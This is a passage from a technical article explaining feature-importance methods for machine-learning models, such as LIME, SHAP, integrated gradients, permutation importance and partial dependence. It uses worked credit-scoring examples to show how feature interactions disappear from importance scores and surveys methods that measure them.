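# Feature-importance explanations of AI models: what they show and what they miss

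## What a feature-importance explanation reports

A feature-importance explanation lists the inputs to a machine-learning model, called features, and gives each a number for how much it mattered. This number is called a feature attribution, or importance score. In a lending model, the features might be income, debt and years at the current address; in a model that classifies X-rays, they are pixels. Lenders, hospitals and scientists compute these lists because many of the models they now use contain no rule that a person could read.

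A linear regression, an older kind of statistical model, multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so anyone who has the weights knows what the model does. Industry and academia have since moved toward neural networks and toward random forests and gradient boosting, which both combine many decision trees. These models often predict better. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, attribute this partly to their ability to fit curved relationships and combined effects automatically, where the user of a classical model has to specify each one by hand. The same paper also lists studies, some of them on credit scoring, in which simple models performed comparably well. The newer models have thousands or millions of internal parameters that mean nothing individually. Gradient boosting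 made up 32% of the AI uses that firms reported in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), far more than any other model type.

Importance scores are post-hoc explanations, meaning that an analyst computes them after training by examining or querying the finished model. A local explanation covers one decision, such as a refused loan, while a global explanation summarises the model's behaviour over many cases. A feature's importance can differ a good deal between the two. For example, a past bankruptcy may decide the few loan applications that contain one but still rank low across all applications.

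### A model that its scores describe completely

Suppose a lender uses only two features and this formula:

score = 10 + 0.4 × income (in thousands of pounds) + 2 × years at address

The lender approves anyone who scores 34 or more. The average applicant earns £40,000, has lived at the same address for 8 years, and scores 42. The lender refuses one applicant who earns £30,000, has lived at the same address for 3 years, and scores 28.

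This applicant scores 28, and the average is 42. The applicant's income is 10 units below average, and each unit is worth 0.4 points, so income has an importance score of −4. Time at address is 5 years below average, and each year is worth 2 points, so its importance score is −10. The two importance scores add up to −14, exactly the gap between this applicant's score and the average. This property is called completeness. The average applicant is the baseline here, the reference against which the explanation compares the case.

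In this model the two scores give away everything. A reader who also has the applicant's data and the averages can divide −4 by −10 to recover the weight 0.4, divide −10 by −5 to recover the weight 2, and then work out the constant 10. From one refusal the reader could calculate the score of every other applicant, and could tell this one that an extra £5,000 of income adds 2 points however long anyone has lived anywhere. (The trick fails only for an applicant who is exactly average on some feature, whose score is then zero whatever the weight.)

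All this holds only if the features don't interact. Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other, for example if income mattered only for people who had lived at their address for more than five years. One number per feature is then not enough to reconstruct the model.

Even in the simple case, the scores depend on the baseline. If we compare the same applicant with somebody who earns £25,000 and has lived at their address for 8 years, the income score changes from −4 to +2, although the model and the applicant are the same. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the usual baselines: a vector of zeros, the population average, a sample of real cases, or something made for the type of data, such as a blurred copy of an image.

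### LIME: a straight line fitted near one case

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) relies on the fact that many curved surfaces look flat up close. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) designed it to work on any classifier, with access only to the classifier's outputs.

1. Describe the case in parts that a person can recognise. For a text these are words, for an image patches of similar pixels. Each part is either present or absent.
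2. Make many variants of the case, often several thousand, by switching off parts at random.
3. Run the complex model on every variant and record its output.
4. Give each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original case.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, using no more than a set number of parts. Its coefficients are the importance scores.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

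$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the complex model, $z$ is a variant of the case $x$, and $z'$ is the same variant written as a row of ones and zeros that mark which parts are present or absent. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance between $z$ and $x$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The last term, $\Omega(g)$, penalises long explanations. In Ribeiro and colleagues' example, a model predicts that a patient has flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

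A line fitted to the lender's two features would be the lender's formula, with weights 0.4 and 2. For a curved model, the result depends on $\sigma$, which sets how large a neighbourhood counts as near. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a model may curve so sharply around a case that no straight line describes it faithfully. They suggest measuring how well the line fits the sampled variants and showing the result to the user. LIME's scores also need not add up to any particular total.

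### SHAP: an average over every order

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) has completeness built in. It borrows a formula that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its players. Statisticians were applying the same idea to linear regression decades ago: Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, trace this use to 1987. The name SHAP and the link with LIME came from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The features are the players, and the winnings are the prediction. The score of feature $i$ is

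$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

- $F$ is the set of all features, and $S$ is any group of them that leaves out $i$. The sum runs over every such group, including the empty one.
- $v(S)$ is the output to expect from the model when only the features in $S$ are known. With nothing known it is the average prediction; with everything known it is the actual prediction.
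- The square bracket holds the change in that expectation when $i$ joins the group.
- The fraction is the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

A SHAP score is the change in the expected output when a feature's value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. The lender's model has two features, so there are two orders. If income becomes known first, the expected score falls from 42 to 38. If address becomes known first, it falls from 42 to 32, then to 28 once income is known. Income lowers the expected score by 4 in both orders, so its SHAP score of −4 is accurate for each. If the two features interacted, income's effect could be 0 in one order and −8 in the other, and its SHAP score would still be −4.

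Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that give each feature one additive score, only this formula has all three of the following properties. The first is completeness, which they call local accuracy. The second is that a missing feature scores zero. The third is consistency, which means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every context, that feature's score cannot fall.

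The proof takes $v$ as given, but the analyst has to choose it, because most models cannot run with an input missing. The analyst can fill the gap with values drawn from the whole population, which Kumar and colleagues call the interventional version, or only from people who resemble the applicant on the known features, which is the conditional version. Suppose older applicants have mostly lived longer at their addresses, and someone adds age to the list of features although the lender's formula has no term for it. Age scores exactly zero in the interventional version but gets a nonzero score in the conditional version, because knowing a person's age changes how long one expects them to have lived at their address. Researchers disagree about which answer is right, and the disagreement matters most where a permitted feature carries information about a forbidden one.

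The computation needed for an exact calculation grows quickly with the number of features, and twenty features already form more than a million groups. The general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, therefore samples groups and fits a weighted linear regression to the results, much as LIME does, but with weights chosen to recover the Shapley formula. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by default, SHAP needs about 500 extra runs of the model for every case it explains and LIME about 5,000. For models made of decision trees, a faster algorithm called TreeSHAP calculates the expectations directly from the trees, without sampling.

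### Gradients and integrated gradients

For neural networks, gradients offer a quick way to measure feature importance. The gradient of the output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes as that feature changes slightly, and the software that trains a network already computes such rates. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses gradients to mark the pixels that matter to an image classifier. In a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight is its importance, so the paper approximates the network near a given image by a linear function whose weights are the gradients. One backward pass through the network gives a score for every pixel. For the lender's formula, the gradients are 0.4 and 2 for every applicant.

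A gradient can mislead because it describes only the immediate surroundings of a case. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At $x=2$ the function is flat, so the gradient is zero, even though $x$ is the only input and the sole reason the output is 1 instead of 0.

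Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects the gradient along the whole straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the case $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The first factor is how far feature $i$ is from its baseline value. The integral is the average slope in that feature's direction as $\alpha$ goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case. In the example, the distance is 2 and the slope is 1 for half the path and 0 for the rest. The average slope is therefore 0.5, and the attribution is 1, the correct value. The scores always add up to the output at the case minus the output at the baseline. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough to approximate the integral. For images, the baseline is usually a black image.

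With the average applicant as baseline, integrated gradients gives the lender's model the same −4 and −10 as SHAP, but the two methods differ on other functions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1,x_2)$, the smaller of two numbers. Between a baseline of (0, 0) and a case of (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients credits all of this rise to $x_1$, the smaller number, while the Shapley formula credits half to each number. Both attributions are complete, and they call a preference for either one "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey conclude more generally that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method." They cite an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

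### Scores and curves for a whole population

Permutation importance is a global score, and it measures something else: how much a feature helps the model to be accurate. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 together with random forests. An analyst measures the model's error on a set of cases with known outcomes, shuffles one feature's values among the cases so that they no longer carry any information, and measures the error again. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a model's reliance on the feature as a ratio:

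$$\mathrm{MR}(f)=\frac{\text{expected error with the feature shuffled}}{\text{expected error with the data intact}}$$

A value of 2 means that shuffling doubles the error, and a value of 1 means that shuffling does not change it. This calculation requires both the lender's formula and records of who repaid. LIME, SHAP and gradients do not use outcomes.

A simulation by Molnar and colleagues shows how much the two kinds of score can differ. They trained a gradient-boosting model on 20 features of pure noise to predict a target that was also noise. Because there was so little data, the model overfitted to chance patterns. Permutation importance on fresh data correctly scored every feature at zero, since none of them helped to predict the target. SHAP gave the features sizeable scores, which was also correct, since the model's output did depend on them.

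Partial dependence gives a curve instead of a number. It comes from Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, the paper on gradient boosting. To find the partial dependence at an income of £30,000, an analyst takes all $n$ people in the data, sets everybody's income to £30,000, leaves their other features alone, runs the model on each and averages the outputs. Repeating this for other incomes traces the curve

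$$\hat f_S(x_S)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat f\big(x_S,x_C^{(i)}\big)$$

where $x_S$ is the value under study and $x_C^{(i)}$ stands for person $i$'s other features. For a linear model the curve is always a straight line. The lender's has a slope of 0.4 and passes through 38 at £30,000, the same 38 that appeared in the SHAP calculation when only income was known.

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* that an attribution is a single number, while a curve covers the feature's entire range. In a bicycle-rental model from the textbook chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, predicted rentals climb with temperature up to about 20°C, level off, and dip near 30°C. A single score for temperature could not show this shape. But partial dependence curves average over combinations of features that could hardly occur.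 If a model uses height and weight, the average for a height of two metres is calculated with everyone's actual weight, including weights under 50 kilograms. Interventional SHAP and permutation importance create the same kind of unrealistic case.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision, and it contains no importance scores. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed it in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* for people affected by automated decisions. In their example, a loan applicant who earns £30,000 is refused and learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. In their definition, all other variables stay constant, and the ideal change is the smallest one that would alter the decision.

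The applicant in the worked example needs 6 more points. Either an income of £45,000 or three more years at the same address would supply them. Which change is smaller depends on how one weighs pounds against years. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals, chosen with regard to what they can change. The importance scores, −4 and −10, don't include the approval threshold of 34. To work out the advice from these scores, the applicant would also need the threshold and the weights, and the model would have to be linear.

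### How widely people use the scores, and for what

LIME and SHAP together have more than 100,000 citations, and Rawal and colleagues describe them as the most common explanation methods in practice. *XAI-Arena* (2026) lists five widely used methods: LIME, SHAP, counterfactuals, partial dependence and permutation importance. The Bank of England survey drew 118 responses. Among the firms already using AI, 81% applied some explanation method, 72% used feature importance and 64% used SHAP.

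Medical research shows a similar pattern, with some exceptions. *Explainable AI in healthcare*, a 2026 review of 36 studies, found SHAP in about 21 and LIME in about 11. *Explainable Machine Learning Predictive Models for Surgical Site Infections* counted 47 opaque models for predicting infections after surgery whose developers named an explanation method, of which 27 used SHAP and 7 used permutation importance. By contrast, *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* counted 45 studies with plain importance rankings and only 9 with SHAP. Publication counts are a poor guide to what happens on hospital wards. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of sepsis models, notes that researchers mostly used the methods to rank features over all patients, and that few studies tied the output to a treatment decision or a clinician's behaviour.

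People bring at least five purposes to the scores:

- Debugging a model. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christian and atheist with 94% accuracy, and LIME revealed that it did so partly from words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers.
- Auditing a model for forbidden influences. Fisher and colleagues wanted to know how far COMPAS, a proprietary score of reoffending risk in US courts, depends on race and sex.
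- Advising an applicant on what to change before applying again.
- Contesting a decision, which takes grounds for saying that it was wrong.
- Learning about the world. Some scientists train a model on data about a disease, say, and treat the features with high scores as hypotheses about its causes.

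## How interactions disappear from importance scores

Two scores were enough to reconstruct the lender's formula because its features do not interact. Two small invented models show what happens to an interaction in a list of scores.

### Two models with identical scores

Both models predict an applicant's risk of default from two yes/no flags on their credit file. The flags are independent and each is present for half of applicants, so each of the four combinations covers a quarter of them.

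| Predicted risk | Both flags | Only A | Only B | Neither | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Model 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

For an applicant with both flags, SHAP gives each flag a score of 0.2 in both models. In Model 1, knowing about flag A raises the expected risk from 0.5 to 0.7, the average of 0.9 and 0.5, and knowing about flag B as well raises it to 0.9. Each flag adds 0.2 in either order. In Model 2, knowing about flag A alone changes nothing, because half the applicants with that flag have a risk of 0.9 and half have a risk of 0.1. Only the second flag to become known raises the expected risk, from 0.5 to 0.9. Each flag therefore contributes 0 in one order and 0.4 in the other, and SHAP averages the two to get 0.2.

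The applicant would get the same explanation from either model: an average of 0.5, plus 0.2 for flag A, plus 0.2 for flag B. But clearing one flag lowers the risk to 0.5 in Model 1 and to 0.1 in Model 2. Clearing both lowers it to 0.1 in Model 1 and leaves it at 0.9 in Model 2. Someone who read the two scores as a list of things to fix would lower the risk with each fix under Model 1, but under Model 2 the second fix would raise it back to 0.9.

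Model 2 is an extreme case, but milder reversals are common. Tan and colleagues trained a neural network on Bikeshare, hourly records from a bicycle-rental scheme. Demand peaks at 7–9am and 5–7pm on working days, but at weekends it is very low at those hours and peaks around midday. So 8am raises the prediction on a Tuesday and lowers it on a Sunday.

Averaging scores over many applicants does not necessarily reveal an interaction. The average absolute SHAP value, a common global score, is 0.2 for each flag in both models. The difference between the models appears only when someone compares signed scores across applicants. In Model 1, having flag A scores +0.2 for everyone who has it, while in Model 2 it scores +0.2 for applicants who also have flag B and −0.2 for those who don't. Herbinger (2023), in *On Grouping and Partitioning Approaches in Interpretable Machine Learning*, recommends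 looking for this kind of spread in a SHAP dependence plot, which plots each person's feature value against its score. An auditor who can compute thousands of explanations can therefore see that interactions exist, though an applicant with a single explanation cannot. *TT-FSI* (2026), a paper on computing interactions, overstates the problem when it calls them "invisible to standard SHAP analysis".

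Changing the baseline replaces this problem with another. If the comparison is with an applicant who has neither flag, SHAP gives each flag 0.4 in Model 1 and 0 in Model 2. The models now look different, but a reader would conclude that the flags don't matter in Model 2. Each zero is the average of −0.8 when the flags are added in one order and +0.8 when they are added in the other.

LIME has a different problem, in that its coefficients can depend on the width of the neighbourhood. In Model 1 it gives each flag 0.4 at any width, because a linear function fits the model exactly. In Model 2 the coefficient falls from almost 0.8 in a very narrow neighbourhood to 0 when all four combinations have equal weight. A coefficient of 0.8 is correct for clearing one flag, but it implies a risk of −0.7 when both are cleared.

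### Average, main effects and interaction

Partial dependence loses the interaction. In Model 1, the average prediction rises from 0.3 if nobody has flag A to 0.7 if everybody has it. In Model 2, it is 0.5 in both cases, so the curve is flat, as it would be for a feature the model never used.

Functional ANOVA, a decomposition that goes back to work by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding in 1948, keeps the missing part. It writes a prediction as an average, plus a main effect for each feature, plus an interaction for each pair, each triple and so on. For independent features, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, give the part that belongs to a group of features $S$ as

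$$f_S(x_S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\;\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_T=x_T\big]$$

The sum runs over all groups $T$ inside $S$, including the empty one and $S$ itself. The expectation is the average prediction when only the features in $T$ are known, and the alternating signs subtract what the smaller groups already account for. A single flag's part is the expected risk with that flag known, minus the average risk. For the applicant with both flags, the pair's part is 0.9 − 0.7 − 0.7 + 0.5 = 0 in Model 1 and 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.4 in Model 2.

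| Applicant with both flags | Average | Flag A alone | Flag B alone | Interaction | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

SHAP scores follow from this table by a simple rule. When features are independent, each feature receives its own main effect plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in:

$$\phi_i(x)=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{f_S(x_S)}{|S|}$$

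SHAP splits a pair's interaction equally between its two features, and a triple's equally among its three. The score is therefore 0.2 in both models: 0.2 + 0/2 in Model 1 and 0 + 0.4/2 in Model 2. Readers can calculate the SHAP scores from the table but cannot recover the table from the scores. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) traces the rule to the economist John Harsanyi, who in 1963 described the Shapley value as an equal division of what each group of players earns beyond its subgroups.

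Dividing an interaction equally among the features involved is one of several conventions. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2018) places it between two simpler ones. A main-effect measure leaves out interactions, so it undercounts a feature that acts mainly through them. A total-effect measure credits the whole interaction to every feature involved, so it counts the interaction more than once. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) calls the main-effect option "pure", equal division "partial" and the total-effect option "full".

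| Score of each flag, applicant with both | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect (pure) | 0.2 | 0 |
| SHAP (partial) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total effect (full) | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The total effects in Model 2 add up to 0.8, twice the gap they are meant to explain, so completeness fails. However, reporting the main and total effects side by side would distinguish the two models, which SHAP does not do. Tan and colleagues do not single out any convention as the correct one. Popular methods follow different conventions. Permutation importance, for example, includes all of a feature's interactions. Herbinger and colleagues trace disagreements between methods to how much of each interaction a method counts and how it treats correlated features.

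An interaction can also appear as a main effect. Tan and colleagues simulated 50,000 cases from a known function and trained a neural network on them. One term in the function was $x_1x_2$, with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1. For any value of $x_1$, this product averages to zero over $x_2$, so the term did not affect the curve for either feature. Another term was $|x_3|^{2|x_4|}$, which averages to $1/(2|x_4|+1)$ over $x_3$. This average peaks at $x_4=0$, and the peak appeared in the curve for $x_4$ as though it were an effect of $x_4$ alone.

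### Methods that report interactions

*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) proposed **individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves**, one per person, which show how that person's prediction would change if one feature changed and the rest stayed the same. The partial dependence curve is the average of these curves. In Model 2, the curve for an applicant with flag B rises from 0.1 to 0.9 when flag A is added, while the curve for an applicant without flag B falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The two curves cross at 0.5, and their average is flat at that value. In Model 1, both curves rise by 0.4 and stay parallel.

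*Peeking Inside the Black Box* gives a continuous example of the same problem. In its simulated data, the outcome falls by 5 for each unit of $x_2$ if $x_3$ is negative and rises by 5 if it is not, and $x_3$ has no other influence. A fitted model's average prediction hardly varies with $x_3$, though the curves for individual observations jump up or down near $x_3 = 0$. Plotting the slopes of these curves shows more clearly where the interaction occurs, which in the fitted model is almost entirely between $x_3 = -0.025$ and $x_3 = 0.025$. Molnar and colleagues got a similar result from a random forest, in which the partial dependence on a feature with a strong effect was nearly flat.

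ICE curves that are not parallel show that a feature interacts with another feature, but not which one. When a plot has curves for hundreds of people, it can also be hard to judge how strong the interaction is.

**Friedman's H-statistic**, which Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu introduced in 2008, puts a number on the strength. If two features do not interact, their joint partial dependence is the sum of their separate ones. The statistic measures how far this fails:

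$$H_{jk}^2=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^n\big[h_{jk}(x_j^{(i)},x_k^{(i)})-h_j(x_j^{(i)})-h_k(x_k^{(i)})\big]^2}{\sum_{i=1}^n h_{jk}(x_j^{(i)},x_k^{(i)})^2}$$

Here $h_{jk}$ is the joint partial dependence of features $j$ and $k$, and $h_j$ and $h_k$ are their separate partial dependences. All three are shifted to average zero, and the sums run over the $n$ people in the data. The result is the share of the pair's joint variation that comes from the interaction. For the two flags it is 0 in Model 1 and 1 in Model 2. A variant compares one feature with all the others together, so a first screening needs only one number per feature.

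Herbinger explains that the denominator causes a problem because it differs from pair to pair. Suppose one pair of flags shifts the risk by ±0.1 only through an interaction, so its statistic is 1. A second pair has the same interaction, but each of its flags also has a main effect of ±0.1, so its statistic is 1/3. A ranking would put the first pair far ahead, although the interactions are equally large. Correlation between the features in a pair can also distort the ranking.

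**Shapley interaction indices** measure an interaction for a single prediction. The usual one averages over groups of features, as SHAP does, but it asks what a pair adds beyond its members. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) states it as

$$\phi_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-2)!}{(|F|-1)!}\big[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)\big]$$

where $F$ is the set of all features and $v$ is the expected output when only some are known, as before. The square bracket compares four situations: both features known, only one, only the other, and neither. A positive index means that the two features together raise the output by more than the sum of their separate contributions. A negative index means that they raise it by less, as happens when two features carry the same information. With two flags the only group $S$ is the empty one, so the index for the applicant with both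 flags is the interaction from the table, 0 or 0.4.

*From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios* (2026) uses the index to split each feature's ordinary Shapley value into a main part and an interaction part. It assigns half of each pair's interaction to each member, adds up a feature's halves to get its interaction part, and subtracts that from the Shapley value to get the main part. For a flag in Model 2, the main part is 0 and the interaction part is 0.2. A lender could print both numbers where it now prints one.

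An analyst who can compute **functional ANOVA** can answer more questions with it than with any of the other methods. Herbinger gives the example of a bank whose model predicts credit scores from age, profession, savings and loan amount. The main effect of age describes what age does by itself. If age matters more in some professions than in others, the age–profession term is not zero, and if savings change that pattern, there is also a three-way term. If a model's interaction terms are all small, a simpler, readable model could probably replace it.

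The formula above assumes that features are independent, which is rarely true of credit data. Age and savings rise together, and so do income and loan amount. Dependence changes what counts as an interaction. For example, if the two flags always occurred together, Model 2 would predict 0.9 for everybody and there would be nothing to divide up. The statistician Giles Hooker extended the decomposition to dependent features in 2007, but his version requires solving for all the parts at once instead of one after another. For features that take a limited number of values, such as yes/no flags or professions, Ferrere and colleagues found an exact solution in the form of a system of linear equations.

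The system has one unknown for each possible combination of values. An ordinary computer can solve it for up to about 10,000 combinations, which allows at most thirteen yes/no features. For larger problems, the method uses only the combinations that occur in the data. The decomposition is then no longer unique, so the method uses the one that relies most on main effects and interactions between pairs of features.

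**Regional effect plots** show a feature's average effect separately for groups of people within which that effect is roughly the same for everyone. *REPID* (Herbinger et al., 2022) starts from the ICE curves for one feature. It tries splitting people by the values of each of the other features, keeps the split that makes the curves within each group most alike, and repeats the search inside the groups. It then draws one average curve per group. In Model 2, a single split on flag B is enough, giving a curve for flag A that rises from 0.1 to 0.9 in one group and falls from 0.9 to 0.1 in the other. The split also identifies the feature responsible for the difference, which ICE curves alone do not. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) extended the method to other kinds of curve, including SHAP dependence, and added bands that show how much variation remains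 inside each group.

Herbinger and colleagues measured how well this works on bicycle-rental data, using a gradient-boosting model with ten features. One level of splitting left 30% of the original disagreement between individual curves and their average, two levels left 12%, and three left 4%. The figures for a neural network and a random forest were almost the same. The algorithm split on working days and on the hour, which separated the commuter peaks from the weekend afternoons. However, three levels can produce eight groups, which leaves a reader with eight curves to study for each feature.

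Regional plots suit interactions that switch on and off. Where an effect changes gradually, for instance if the influence of the hour depends smoothly on temperature, they need many groups to follow it. Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues (2026), in *SAILS*, take another route for these cases:

1. Divide the range of one feature into short intervals.
2. In each interval, calculate for every person how steeply the prediction changes with the feature.
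3. Within an interval, treat any difference in steepness between people as the work of interactions, since the feature's own value is practically the same for all of them.
4. Fit smooth curves that relate these differences to the other features.

For the function $x_1^3+x_2+0.5x_1x_2$, the slope with respect to $x_1$ is $3x_1^2+0.5x_2$. When $x_1$ is fixed, only the $0.5x_2$ term varies, and it comes entirely from the interaction. The fitted curves show the interaction's strength and its form, such as whether the second feature simply scales the effect of the first. In its developers' tests, the method works for pairs but has trouble with strongly correlated features and with interactions among three or more features.

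### The cost of looking at every combination

A credit model with thirty features, a modest number, has 435 pairs of features and 4,060 triples. Calculating an exact Shapley interaction index requires the expected output for every possible group of features, and thirty features form more than a billion groups. A related index, the faithful Shapley interaction, uses the scores for features and pairs that together best reproduce the model's outputs. According to *TT-FSI*, the number of steps needed to calculate this index exactly grows as $d^\ell\,2^d$ for $d$ features and interactions of up to $\ell$ features. For pairs among thirty features, that comes to about a trillion steps.

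Much of the work of 2025 and 2026 gets around this by training a second model that imitates the first and whose interactions are quick to calculate. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) hide random groups of features, record the model's output each time, and train boosted decision trees to predict the output from which features were left visible. They then calculate the trees' interactions exactly, with one pass over the trees for each interaction. Two features that never occur on the same path through a tree have an interaction of zero, so most of the 435 pairs may be ruled out immediately.

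The imitation is never perfect, and a second step estimates what it missed. The noise in that estimate grows with the number of features and even faster with the size of the interaction, so Thies and colleagues recommend the step mainly for models with fewer than 30 features. Across 54 datasets, their method had lower errors than the best earlier ones, often by orders of magnitude. The advantage held for neural networks as well as for tree-based models, which made up a good part of the tabular tests and may be easier to imitate with trees.

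Other researchers build the imitation from tensor networks, which store a very large table as a set of small linked arrays. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) switches the two features of a pair on and off in all four combinations and handles the remaining features together. *TN-SHAP-G* explains why this takes little computation. Once the imitation has the right form, the index is the integral of a polynomial whose degree is at most two less than the number of features. For thirty features, 29 points determine this polynomial, so the index can be computed without evaluating a billion groups of features. *TT-FSI* applies a similar compression to the faithful index.

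These methods have made pairwise interactions practical to compute for models of ordinary size, but 435 interaction scores are no easier to understand than the model was. Most methods also stop at pairs. Heiß and colleagues defend this by arguing that main effects and pairs often describe a model adequately. They suggest checking the fit, because a poor fit can be a sign of higher-order interactions.

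A developer can also limit interactions before training. *midr* (2025), which presents software for approximating opaque models by main effects and interactions, notes that a model that adds up trees of depth $h$ contains no interaction among more than $h$ features. Trees of depth 1 therefore allow no interactions on the model's own scale, and trees of depth 2 allow only pairwise ones.

### Where an additive summary is accurate enough

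Defenders of importance scores can answer that features interact only weakly in many models, so a list without interactions leaves out very little. The best-known evidence comes from Tan and colleagues, who began their comparison in 2018 with fairly small neural networks of two hidden layers. They used distillation, which means training a second, readable model to imitate the network's outputs. One version was additive, with a single curve per feature, and another could also include interactions between pairs of features. They then tested each readable model on new data, using it in place of the network to make predictions.

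| Dataset | Measure | Neural network | Additive curves | Curves plus pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bikeshare (rentals) | Error, lower is better | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Loan (online lender) | Error, lower is better | 1.91 | 2.35 | 2.13 |
| Magic (telescope signals) | Ranking accuracy, % | 94.06 | 90.75 | 90.75 |
| Pneumonia (patient risk) | Ranking accuracy, % | 82.18 | 82.24 | 82.23 |
| FICO (credit) | Ranking accuracy, % | 79.37 | 79.42 | 79.44 |

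On the FICO and pneumonia data, the additive curves predicted as well as the network did, and adding pairs did not help. On Bikeshare, the curves had more than twice the network's error, and adding pairs removed well over half of the difference. Tan and colleagues concluded that modelling interactions can be unnecessary on some datasets and extremely important on others. Interactions mattered on only one of the two credit datasets, so a lender cannot assume that they do or don't matter in its own credit model. It can run the same comparison on that model and publish the result next to the scores.

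The curves and the network can be equally accurate and still disagree about individual cases. Tan and colleagues measured this disagreement on the log-odds scale that classifiers use internally. The typical difference was 0.15 for FICO, which moves a risk of 50% by less than 4 percentage points. For pneumonia it was 0.35, which moves the same risk by almost 9 points.

The choice of summary also affects the error. Averaging SHAP scores into one curve per feature gave an error of 1.02 on Bikeshare, slightly higher than that of the distilled curves, and 5.10 on the loan data, more than twice theirs. When every case kept its own list of SHAP scores, the error on Bikeshare was 0.37, almost the same as the network's. Completeness guarantees this close match because each list must add up to the prediction. The low error is not evidence that the lists describe interactions, because the two-flag models'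 lists also add up perfectly without describing them.

Additive summaries also have the advantage of being readable. Tan and colleagues recruited 50 people with some training in machine learning and gave each one explanation of the Bikeshare network. In the first round, 24 people saw either five additive curves or a decision tree, which can represent interactions, using the same five features. Of those with curves, 45% ranked all five features correctly, compared with none of those with the tree. A third of the curve group noticed an error in the data, which showed higher demand in winter than in spring, compared with 8% of the tree group. The curve group took 11.7 minutes on average, and the tree group took 17.5.

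The result reversed when participants were asked how the prediction changes when one feature changes, which is the question closest to an applicant's. In a later round with only two features, everyone who had a tree calculated the change correctly, compared with 14% of those who had curves. The groups were very small, and nobody in the study saw curves combined with pairs.

An additive description of a model can be accurate on average and still be very wrong about rare cases. Suppose two independent flags each appear in 1% of applicants, and a model predicts a risk of 0.9 for people with both flags and 0.1 for everybody else. The best additive description of this model has a typical error of 0.008, so it would pass almost any test of overall fit. But for the one applicant in 10,000 who has both flags, it predicts a risk of 0.12 when the model predicts 0.9.

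## Theorems on what an importance score can establish

The two-flag models have identical scores but call for opposite advice. They are artificial, though, and such pairs might be rare among real models. Three groups of researchers have proved theorems about how far the problem extends. The first group asked whether a score shows what happens when its feature changes, the second whether an explanation narrows down the model at all, and the third whether the ranking of features matches what decided the case.

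### Predicting the effect of a change

An applicant who learns that income scored −10 may want to know whether earning slightly more would help. The three models below use only income. Each explanation compares an applicant who earns £30,000 with a baseline applicant who earns £40,000. The output follows a straight line between the incomes shown.

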